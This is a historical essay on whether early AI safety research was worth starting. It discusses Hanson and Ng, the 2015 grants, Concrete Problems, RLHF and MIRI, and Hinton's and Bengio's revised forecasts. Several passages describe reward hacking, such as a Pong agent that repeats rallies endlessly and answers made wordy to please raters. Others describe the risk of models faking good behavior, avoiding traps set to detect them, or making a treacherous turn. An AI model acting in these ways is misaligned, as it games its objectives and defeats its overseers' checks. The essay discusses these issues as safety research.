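Hanson's argument depends heavily on whether AI progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few big breakthroughs. If human-level AI requires one breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, and the average wait is 200 years, it has a 1 in 200 chance of coming next year. Hanson considered that high enough to justify preparing. If human-level AI instead requires thousands of small advances and researchers are about halfway there, they are very unlikely to finish in the next five years, and people will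 see it approaching.

He thought the evidence suggested that progress comes mostly from small advances. The best locomotives of the past two centuries improved mostly in small steps, and the few most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of its citations. He admitted that AlphaGo was a large advance, but said it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

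This is good evidence against a takeover that nobody sees coming. But progress can be smooth and still fast, and ten years' warning is too little for a problem that takes twenty years to solve. Hanson's argument therefore also depended on AI being far away, and he thought it was at least a century off and perhaps several. Researchers' forecasts for AI as a whole were usually about 40 or 50 years, but he put more trust in their estimates of how far their own specialties had come in twenty years. He had some reason to distrust the forecasts. In one survey, researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs to machines than for machines being able to do nearly everything, though this inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong.

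The researchers polled in the best-known survey of the time mostly agreed with Hanson about takeoff but disagreed with him about dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent thought it had an even chance of existing by 2040. They gave only a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of its arrival, but a 75 percent chance within thirty.

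Even a 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff may justify work now. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, extra effort today does more good if takeoff is fast, because in a slow takeoff many more people will work on the problem once they see it coming.

Others argued that the problem could be urgent even without a fast takeoff. Wei Dai (2019) gives several reasons in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson drafted in 2017. Property rights might not protect people from machines far more capable than they are, even if no single machine takes over. Alignment might also make AI systems more expensive to build and run, so aligned systems might never catch up if companies deployed unaligned ones first. And a change that seems slow to fast-thinking machines could still be quick for people. The point about cost is the strongest, because it applies even to an industry that develops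 gradually and visibly. Hanson named entrenched designs as the main reason control gets harder to add later, though he thought people could pay to change them if control mattered enough.

Even Hanson wanted some people working on AI risk, because someone has to be able to tell when the time has come. He thought ten people, the number on Ng's committee, might be enough to think about the problem in general terms, and a hundred probably would be. He suggested setting up a system to track progress in AI and announce when to start. He worried more about the many enthusiasts outside research. He said supporters of space colonization had claimed for fifty years that its time had come, so nobody would believe them when it did, and he feared the same would happen with AI.

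### An illustrative model

A simple calculation illustrates how much these disagreements matter. Every number in it is an assumption except the forecast dates, which come from Müller and Bostrom. Suppose preparing for human-level AI takes 20 years of effective work. Each year of work after 2030 counts in full, but each earlier year counts as only a fraction *q* of a year because researchers understand the problem less well. If they wait until 2030 to start, they finish in 2050. If they start in 2015, they have done 15*q* effective years of work by 2030, so they finish in 2050 − 15*q*.

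The median answers in the survey were a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. If the chance rises in a straight line between those dates, it grows by about 2.2 percentage points a year until 2040 and 1.1 points a year after that. People who wait until 2050 would therefore have a 61 percent chance of being too late.

| Plan | Preparation finished | Chance that AI arrives first |
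|---|---|---|
| Wait until 2030 | 2050 | 61% |
| Start in 2015, *q* = 0.1 | mid-2048 | 60% |
| Start in 2015, *q* = 0.2 | 2047 | 58% |
| Start in 2015, *q* = 0.5 | mid-2042 | 53% |
| Start in 2015, *q* = 1 | 2035 | 39% |

In 2015, waiting was risky even with a median date of 2040. If early work is as good as later work, starting at once reduces the chance of being too late by 22 percentage points. If early work is a fifth as good, the reduction is only about 3 points, and at Ord's figure of a tenth it is less than 2.

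When Ng said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, he was in effect saying that *q* was close to zero. If he was right, an early start would have achieved almost nothing even if AI was fairly near. Nobody could measure *q* in 2015, and the best evidence about it is what the early researchers later produced.

The dates matter too. If each of the three forecast dates were a century later, the chance of AI by 2050 would be below 10 percent, and people would lose little by waiting. Brooks and Hanson thought they were in roughly this situation.

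Ord's advice works better than one would expect from a low *q*. Suppose people do no research before 2030 but recruit and train enough others to work twice as fast afterward. They then finish in 2040, with a 50 percent chance of being too late. That is better than starting research in 2015 with *q* at 0.2 or even 0.5.

The survey asked about a less demanding kind of AI than the human-level AI discussed so far, which can do nearly all intellectual work. Its medians also leave out people who answered "never", about 17 percent of responses for the 90 percent date. Both make the chances in the table somewhat too high. The calculation also treats preparation as all or nothing, although being half prepared may be much safer than not having started.

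The calculation also leaves out cost. Three points might easily justify paying a few dozen researchers but not diverting a large part of a national research budget. The calculation also assumes that work proceeds at a constant pace after 2030. If researchers then have much better tools, perhaps including AI systems that do some of the work, they could catch up quickly, which would be a reason to wait.

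Other omitted factors favor starting early. Companies and governments may settle on designs and rules that are hard to change later, so even modest advice might be very useful if it comes before they choose.

Some of the work may also have to be done in sequence, and readers of Dai's post disagreed about how much. One argued that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources rather than time, so people could save their money and spend it all when the danger was near. Another compared alignment to discovering general relativity and doubted that fifty Einsteins would have discovered it fifty times as fast as one.

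## 2015 to 2026: what the early safety research achieved

In 2015 Ng said he did not know how to work productively on the dangers of advanced AI. Other people soon tried, with more funding than the subject had attracted before. Their results are the best available evidence about *q*, the value of a year of early work as a fraction of the value of a year of later work.

### Musk's $10 million

Within days of the January 2015 open letter, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical work. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), Musk said he acted because so many leading AI researchers had called safety important. The Future of Life Institute held a competition for the money and chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants that July.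 The teams were to share about $7 million over up to three years, including $1,186,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker closely tied to GiveWell.

Three of the teams studied how a machine could learn people's preferences by watching them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University worked on getting them to notice situations their designers hadn't anticipated. Other teams studied economics, autonomous weapons and policy. Some grants were small. AI Impacts, for example, received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the money to pay for a part-time researcher for about a year.

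These sums allow a rough check of Ng's complaint about "a massive misallocation of resources". The grants came to a little over $2 million a year. GiveWell reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's institute in Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million. A few million dollars a year worldwide cannot have taken much money away from retraining truck drivers.

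The value of the funded research is harder to judge. The funders' main worry, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), was that the research might not help. They also regretted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, possibly because some strong applicants had withdrawn over the small budgets. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that the grantees had organized or attended. The program officer, Daniel Dewey, thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising, but had little confidence in these judgments. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were relabeling work they would have done anyway.

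A sympathetic funder was pleased with about a third of the projects, but the grants may have mattered more for the people they drew in. Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher, sat on the review panel. Paul Christiano led one of the funded projects on learning human values, and Jacob Steinhardt used grant money for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. That summer, all three helped write the paper that did most to make safety an ordinary research topic.

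### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to discuss accidents without discussing superintelligence. They thought that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they cited critics who had said so. Instead they imagined a robot that cleans an office, and described five ways in which it might go wrong:

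1. Side effects. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase that stands in its path.
2. Reward hacking. If the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes.
3. Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone, and nobody has time to check every item it picks up. It has to learn from occasional checks.
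4. Safe exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error should try out ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
5. Distributional shift. A robot that learned its job in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap, without any sign that it has made a mistake.

The side-effects problem is a small, testable version of Russell's point about the variables an objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues suggested a toy world in which a program has to move a block past randomly placed vases that its reward does not mention. They also explained why the obvious remedies fail. If the designer penalizes any change from the room's starting state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead penalize the robot for having influence, which one standard measure treats as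 the amount of information its actions can transmit to the world. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes has only two settings, so this measure counts control of it as a single bit.

Reward hacking was already happening. Researchers had used simulated evolution to try to design a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. Learning programs were winning video games by exploiting glitches. Amodei and colleagues conceded that engineers could usually correct such faults in simple systems without much harm, but expected the faults to be more common in more complex systems.

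*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was a much better answer to Ng than the asteroid analogy. It proposed experiments that a graduate student could start right away, and a skeptic about superintelligence could accept all of them. It could not show that solving the problems in a toy world would help with machines far more capable than people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the 2016 paper's five problems and cleaning robot example to introduce the subject.

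### Learning from human preferences

The most successful early work dealt with scalable oversight. Many people can recognize a good backflip, but nobody can easily write a formula that scores one, and a program that learns by trial and error may need feedback on thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way to make a little human judgment go a long way. They worked at DeepMind and at OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. Their method is a loop:

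1. A program acts in a simulated world, at first more or less at random.
2. Software picks pairs of video clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to give each moment of behavior a score.
4. The program practices on its own to earn the highest predicted score, and its new behavior supplies clips for the next comparisons.

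The predictor has to turn choices between clips into scores. It does so by assuming that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B depends on the total score of each:

chance of preferring A = *e*^(score of A) ÷ (*e*^(score of A) + *e*^(score of B))

If the two clips have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers clip A is 50 percent. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. Chess federations use a similar method to rate players from the results of their games.

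In one experiment, the researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. On a set of standard robot-control tasks, 700 comparisons worked almost as well as giving the program the true score. Video games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 comparisons for each, but in Qbert the program never got past the first level. Still, a training run cost only about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the American minimum wage.

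The experiments also produced a new kind of reward hacking. When people made all their comparisons at the start of training, one program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it sometimes repeated the same rally endlessly. Its play scored well with the predictor, which had captured only part of what people wanted. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented the problem.

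Christiano had meant to apply the method to language from the beginning, but it took five years to reach a product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, a program that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. Predicting text is a different task from being helpful, and GPT-3 often ignored instructions or made things up. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate, and then ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward predictor, then trained the model to give answers that the predictor scored highly.

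The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's adjustable connections. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained invented facts, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Later that year OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, and learning from human feedback became a standard part of making a chatbot.

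Christiano and colleagues did this safety research while critics were calling such work premature, and hundreds of millions of people have since used its results. They gave the concerns of Bostrom, Russell and Amodei as a reason for the work, so it was not just a by-product of ordinary engineering. However, other researchers had already been training programs on people's ratings and rankings for years. In 2000, Russell and Andrew Ng published a paper on a related idea, working out an objective from demonstrations of a task. Ng had therefore helped develop one approach to the problem fifteen years before he said he did not know how to work on it, though he had not presented it as a defense against dangerous AI.

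A weakness of the method is that it trains a model to produce what raters like, which is only roughly what people need. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. Learning to look thorough is a mild form of reward hacking. The method also gives raters no help when they can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one.

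### Did it mainly speed up the industry?

Some people in AI safety think that learning from human feedback did more harm than good, because it turned an awkward research tool into a product companies could sell. They argue that attracting customers also attracts investment, which brings dangerous AI closer.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against the charge that it had sped up AI progress. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have found other ways to fix the obvious faults. He made what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that human feedback was the only substantial difference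 between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's release had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good the underlying models already were.

The published results don't settle this. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on examples as well as rankings, so its improvement over GPT-3 doesn't show how much the rankings contributed. Christiano's estimate of a few days is also a guess by someone judging his own work. His claim that others would eventually have developed the method is better supported, because many had tried versions of it. But if the method was coming anyway, the early researchers did less good by hastening it, as well as little harm.

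Christiano replies that the early work was valuable for the research it made possible. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments, so they took no interest in what might go wrong once somebody did. He argues that researchers needed a working version before they could study its failures. This is plausible, and the Pong program is a small example. But it means that a full judgment of the early work depends on whether people went on to solve the harder problems.

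Alignment research probably can't avoid the objection entirely, either. A machine is worth more to its users if it does what they intend, so nearly any practical success in alignment will make AI more profitable.

### The institute's mathematics

MIRI's researchers wanted to understand what good reasoning and planning consist of before anyone built a very capable machine, and they worked mostly with logic and probability theory. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that MIRI had studied some of the same problems they had, but more philosophically and with little attention to modern machine learning.

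One question in this research was how a machine can reason about a world larger than itself. In textbook probability theory, a reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and adjusts how likely each one is as evidence comes in. If the real world is missing from the list, no amount of evidence will add it, and a real machine could never hold a complete description of the world that contains it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason in this situation. Scott Garrabrant worked on another assumption, that a fixed boundary separates an agent from its surroundings, which doesn't hold for a robot that can rewire itself.

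These are real problems, and a solution might outlast any particular kind of AI, as Shannon's proof about ciphers outlasted the machines of 1945. None of this work has yet influenced AI systems nearly as much as learning from preferences has.

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new, mostly unpublished project to find a way to build AI that people could align, without relying on the trial-and-error adjustment that produces neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. By then MIRI was spending just over $7.4 million a year, more than the entire 2015 grants competition had awarded.

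Soares was judging only the project begun in 2017. MIRI continued its published mathematical work, and some of its staff still believed in the theory behind the failed project. But its leaders grew more pessimistic about the field as a whole. By January 2024, MIRI (2024) thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. It made public communication and policy its first priority, though it continued some technical research.

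The strongest evidence for Ng's side is that MIRI's researchers, who had worried longest and had the most reason to find something useful to do, spent years on the problem and judged their main effort a failure. The lack of experimental tests, which Cegłowski had complained about, seems to have hurt them. Christiano's team could watch the Pong program rally forever and work out why, but Soares could not tell whether the MIRI project had failed because the researchers carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

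However, he stopped partly because he thought the work was going too slowly for the time left, a reason that would have surprised the critics of 2015.

### Alexander's three sample problems

In 2015, Alexander argued that useful research was already possible and gave three problems as examples. He expected them to apply to broad classes of machine, whatever their design, so they are a fair test of how much anyone could foresee.

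The first was wireheading, in which a machine tampers with its own reward. Alexander imagined an AI that sets its count of cured cancers to the largest number its memory can hold, then seizes more computers to hold a larger one. Nothing like that has happened, but the wider problem of reward hacking appeared sooner than Alexander expected. He wrote that a lack of ability had so far been the main protection against it, and that even a human-level AI might not manage to tamper with its reward. Much weaker programs could exploit a faulty score, which made the problem easier to study early.

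The problem also appeared in commercial products. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on its trainers' preference for long answers and on over-optimization, in which a model is trained so heavily to score well on a reward predictor that higher scores stop meaning better answers. Amodei and colleagues had described this kind of failure in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot. A robot that uses more bleach has normally done more cleaning, but one that is rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

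Alexander also raised a problem he called the evil genie effect. A computer does what people say and not what they mean, so a machine told to bring about world peace might kill everyone. This problem has shrunk because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing what people usually mean by a request, and nobody has to specify that world peace shouldn't be achieved by killing everyone. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could often follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its extra training had included very few examples of either.

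Alexander had partly expected this. He wrote that AI systems might well be clever enough to understand what people meant, and that the hard part would be making them act on it. GiveWell made the same distinction that summer, explaining that Bostrom and Russell feared that an AI would have a flawed goal, not that it would misunderstand an order.

That part of the problem remained after models learned to interpret language. In 2023 Christiano was still calling for research on cases where a model seems to have information about what people want but does something else.

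Alexander's remaining problem, the enormous but improbable threat of Pascal's Wager, has mattered little so far. Today's chatbots do not choose their words by multiplying probabilities by payoffs. *Concrete Problems* mentioned the problem only in passing, suggesting a cap on the reward a program can receive so that it ignores tiny chances of huge gains. A person who had spent the decade on the problem would have little to show for it, though researchers may yet build a machine for which it matters.

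Of the three problems Alexander raised, one became central, one faded in its familiar form while the harder underlying problem remained, and one has hardly come up. That is a respectable record for a blogger in 2015. The problem that held up best concerns machines that learn from a score, and such machines already existed when he wrote.

### How far can anyone trust the methods?

In his 2023 post, Christiano named two problems that simple versions of learning from human feedback do not solve. People find it hard to judge the consequences of what a model does, and a model might make Bostrom's treacherous turn too quickly for anyone to catch or correct it. Developers would also struggle to estimate, during training, how likely such a turn was. Christiano did not know whether these problems would become fatal before AI transformed society or only afterward. He thought the existing arguments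 made it plausible that models would fake good behavior despite simple countermeasures, but he did not think they justified a probability of 90 percent rather than 50.

Researchers had anticipated that misbehavior would be hard to detect. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested that developers could leave deliberate weaknesses in a system's environment and watch whether it exploited them, but warned that a capable enough system might recognize the trap and avoid it. Early research had made AI much better at doing what people ask under ordinary conditions, but it had not given developers a dependable way to find out what a model would do when the stakes were highest.

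### Could the work have waited?

Much of the early work could have waited. In mid-2017 Christiano's group tried human feedback on the language models of the day, but the results were too poor to pursue. The group needed better models, which other people were building for other reasons. Someone who started in 2020, with GPT-3 available, could have skipped the earlier experiments with backflips and video games. Christiano himself expects, much as Hanson does, that most effective safety work will happen when AI systems are much closer to being dangerous, because only then will they display the failures that researchers most need to study.

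Waiting would also have been risky. Christiano had planned to finish a version for language in the first half of 2018, but later estimated that the work took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. His colleagues first had to build the software for working with large models, then apply the method to small writing tasks, then to summaries, and only then to instructions in general. This is an example of the serial depth that Ord was unsure about. A larger team starting in 2020 would probably have worked faster, but it might not have finished before companies released chatbots to the public.

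Waiting would have saved very little money. The whole first round of grants cost about $7 million, and each run of the 2017 experiments cost less than a restaurant meal for two. The bigger drawback was that the research took years of capable people's time, much of it spent on projects that led nowhere. It would have been hard to avoid this by choosing projects better. In 2015 GiveWell thought it was too early to be confident about which lines of research would matter, and Christiano's project was one of 37 funded in the first round.

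Looking back, *q* seems to have depended on the kind of work. It was well above zero for experiments on existing learning programs, so Ng was wrong to think that nobody could do anything useful. He was nearly right about theories of machines that nobody had yet designed, for which *q* has so far been close to zero. Ord's advice to spend the early years on recruitment also looks good. Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt were all involved in the 2015 grants before they wrote *Concrete Problems*, and the field would have had trouble hiring people with their experience in 2022 if nobody had given such people a reason to acquire it.

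## 2017 to 2023: language models and the researchers who changed their minds

In 2015 Ng said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Over the next eight years, engineers built programs that could converse, translate and write code, mostly by enlarging the kind of network Ng already worked with. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the leading developers of such networks, then decided they had been wrong about how long human-level AI would take.

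### The transformer

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced a new neural network design called the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They tested it mainly on machine translation, the task Ng had picked to show how far AI still had to go.

Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, which tended to lose track of words from far back. A transformer compares every word with every other word. It calculates a score for how well each pair matches, then turns the scores into weights:

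weight that word A gives to word B = *e*^(match of A with B) ÷ sum of *e*^(match of A with each word)

The weights for word A add up to 1. The network then updates its record of A with information from the other words, in proportion to their weights. In Selman's sentence about the Styrofoam table, a trained network can give "table" a large weight when it processes "it". The network repeats this layer after layer. Training, not hand-written rules, determines what counts as a match.

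Researchers call this comparison attention. Bengio's group had used it for translation in 2014, before the transformer existed. The older networks had to work through a text in order, but a transformer can process all the words at once during training. Engineers could therefore train much larger networks on much more text.

### Predictable returns to size

Larger networks improved with unusual regularity. In December 2017 researchers at Baidu, which Ng had left that spring, reported that errors in translation, speech recognition and image recognition fell along smooth curves as the training data grew. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei found similar curves for transformers that predict the next word of a text. As long as data and computing power are not in short supply,

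prediction error ∝ (number of connections)^(−0.076)

Increasing the number of connections tenfold multiplies the error by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a cut of 16 percent. The rule held across networks that differed in size by a factor of about a million. Each further 16 percent cut needs another tenfold increase, so progress was expensive, but a company could estimate the improvement before paying for it.

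GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion connections, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. The curve correctly forecast its average error but not what it would be able to do, so even a researcher who knew the curve could be astonished by the program. A version with 13 billion connections got two-digit additions right about half the time and nearly always failed at three-digit ones. The full-sized version got nearly all two-digit additions and about 80 percent of three-digit additions right.

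Most people first tried such a program when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and passed a simulated bar exam that the previous model had failed. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error from trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

### Ng's condition, and his translation example

Whether the transformer met Ng's condition depends on what counts as a significantly different algorithm. It was a new idea that arrived only two years after he spoke. But engineers train a transformer much as they trained networks in the 1980s, by measuring the error in its output and adjusting each connection slightly to reduce it.

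The bigger change was that language models could learn without people labeling examples for them. Ng had called supervised learning narrow, and it had relied on those labels. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford's 2018 book of interviews with AI researchers, Hinton pointed out that a program that predicts the next word needs no added labels, because the text already contains the right answer. An ordinary supervised method could therefore learn from almost anything people had written. The breakthrough in unsupervised learning that Ng was waiting for came partly from choosing a task whose answers were already in the data.

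Ng had argued that people must learn by a different method from translation software, since they translate better after reading far less. His example was half right. The difference in reading grew, as GPT-3's training text ran to about 300 billion words and pieces of words, hundreds of times what a keen reader reads in a lifetime. But GPT-3 picked up translation while learning to predict text, even though 93 percent of the words in its training data were English and nobody had set out to supply it with paired translations. Given a few examples, it translated French and German into English better than earlier programs that had learned without paired texts.

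People do learn from less data than these programs, as Ng said, but the programs did not need to learn as people do to translate well. GPT-4 was not human-level AI. It invented facts and could not reliably carry out a long project, and in 2023 a skeptic could still argue that reaching human level would require the missing idea. That was harder to believe after larger scale had closed so much of a gap that Ng had blamed on method.

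### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton long thought powerful AI was remote, but he never found the prospect reassuring. At a Royal Society meeting described in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he told Bostrom to expect AI "no sooner than 2070" and put himself "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter asked whether people could control such an AI, and Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

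Three years later Ford asked Hinton when a machine would be able to hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton said probably in 10 to 100 years, with a very small chance of it happening before the end of the next decade. He considered nuclear war and an engineered virus much bigger threats than AI, and said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

In a CBS interview published on March 25, 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said he had until quite recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He would not completely rule out five years. In an interview reposted by Technology Times, he put the critical period 5 to 20 years away, but said it could be one or two years away or as many as 100.

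Hinton announced his departure from Google at the start of May. He had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he quit, according to *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023). *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that". His earlier silence is therefore poor evidence of what he thought, and the silence of other company researchers may not indicate skepticism either.

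Hinton's forecast has been steadier since. In May 2023 he expected superintelligence in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. In April 2025 he expected it in 4 to 19 years, or between 2029 and 2044. PPC Land (2025) reported the newer forecast as a significant acceleration, but apart from his remark that there was "a good chance" of superintelligence arriving within ten years, the change mostly reflected the two years that had passed.

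### Why Hinton thought digital minds might be better

Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. By 2023 he thought they might have two advantages over it.

The simpler advantage is that digital networks can share what they learn. In 2018 he had told Ford that "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and that they would be useless to him anyway, since no two brains are wired alike. People have to teach one another slowly, by explanation and example. Copies of a digital network have identical wiring, so engineers can give each copy different text, work out how each one's connections should change, and apply the average change to all of them:

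new strength = old strength + average of the changes from all copies

In this way, a thousand copies can process a thousand times as much text in the same time. Taylor quotes Hinton comparing this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

His other argument was about how much a network can store. A human brain has at least a hundred trillion connections, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. GPT-3 had less than one five-hundredth as many. But Hinton said in a talk, reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that models such as GPT-4 held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. If so, their way of learning may store more knowledge in each connection than the brain's does.

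Ng had said that people need to read less than programs do to learn, while Hinton said that programs can hold more knowledge than people. They can both be right. A person has an enormous number of connections but a short life, so the brain has to learn a lot from each experience. A language model has fewer connections and far more text to learn from, so it has to compress what it learns.

Hinton's argument about sharing combined ideas he already knew. Engineers had trained networks on many machines at once for about a decade, and in 2018 he already expected advanced AI to consist of communities of systems that learned from one another. The advantage of sharing applied mainly to training. Copies of ChatGPT that talked to different users in 2023 did not learn from each other's conversations as they went along.

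Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought Hinton was giving the models too much credit. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he describes a system that learns that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son but cannot infer that she is his mother. Hinton had written a classic paper on getting networks to infer family relationships almost forty years earlier. The system's failure is a good reason to doubt that a model "knows" a thousand times as much as a person. It has less force against the point about sharing, because engineers can copy connection strengths even if the model's understanding is shallow.

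Hinton's view of the danger changed much less. In the talk Brown reports, he worried that somebody would build machines able to set their own subgoals, and that control would be useful to such machines whatever their other goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis that Bostrom set out in 2014, and Hinton had doubted since at least 2015 that smarter things could be controlled.

### Yoshua Bengio

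In a mid-2010s remark preserved by Slate Star Codex, LeCun quoted Bengio as saying that there was plenty of time. Bengio told Knight (2016), in the interview *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress" in AI. He said machines were still so stupid that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. When Knight asked about AI that improves itself until nobody can control it, Bengio answered, "It's not how AI is built these days." He explained that programs learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialized ways. He agreed that people ought to discuss the long-term consequences, but he worried more about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

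Bengio also gave Knight a test for whether a machine understood language. It would have to read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, and Bengio said "we are still far from that." ChatGPT could usually do this less than seven years later.

In 2018 he was, if anything, more dismissive. He told Ford that he was "not concerned" about a superintelligent AI that kept improving itself and called the idea "science fiction as far as I'm concerned", though he thought it was fine for some people to study the question. He refused to guess when human-level AI would arrive because "we have no clue", but he was sure it would not be in the next few years.

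By then he had some reason to doubt his own judgment of how soon advances would come. In 2014 his group's program had begun to write captions for photographs, and he told Ford that a year earlier he would have said this could not happen within a year. Tomaso Poggio of MIT made a larger error in October 2014, when he predicted that describing the content of an image would take at least another twenty years of research. A month later, according to The New Yorker, Google announced a program that did it.

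After ChatGPT, Bengio changed his forecast and his priorities. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away. He and others had previously thought it was decades or even centuries away. In a question-and-answer essay on his website, he argued that digital machines have advantages over biological ones, and that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention when the stakes are so large. Garrison Lovely, who interviewed him for the magazine *Jacobin*, reports his fear that human-level AI could improve itself until it was in effect a new and more intelligent species. Humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, largely by accident. In 2016 Bengio had set aside the idea of self-improvement because engineers did not build AI that way.

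He has also tried to explain why he did not change his mind sooner. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had met the arguments years before but had not taken them seriously enough. He thought researchers avoid such arguments because they want to feel good about their work, and it hurts to conclude that a career's worth of it might contribute to a disaster. In a July 2024 essay, he answered the usual objections one at a time. His main point was that companies were racing to build superhuman AI although nobody knew how to make it behave as its developers intended.

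Other evidence supports his account. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, wrote in a comment on the forum post by V_V (2016), *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, that he had raised the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". So Bengio heard the arguments about six years before he acted on them. The "science fiction" remark of 2018 suggests that he had not changed his mind much.

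Habit in the field probably mattered as well as private feeling. In *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023), an AI researcher recalled entering the field and assuming that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. Ten years later, the researcher had concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical" and dated back to earlier cycles of hype.

### New evidence and old arguments

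Hinton and Bengio shortened their timelines in response to programs that talked, which nobody could have seen in 2015. The shorter timelines alone were enough to change when preparation should start, even for someone whose opinion of the danger stayed the same. If preparation takes 30 years, roughly as Muehlhauser had guessed, Russell's subtraction gives a latest safe start of 2040 for Hinton's 2015 forecast of 2070, which left 25 years to wait. Hinton's forecast of May 2023 gives a latest safe start between 1998 and 2013, at least ten years before he made it.

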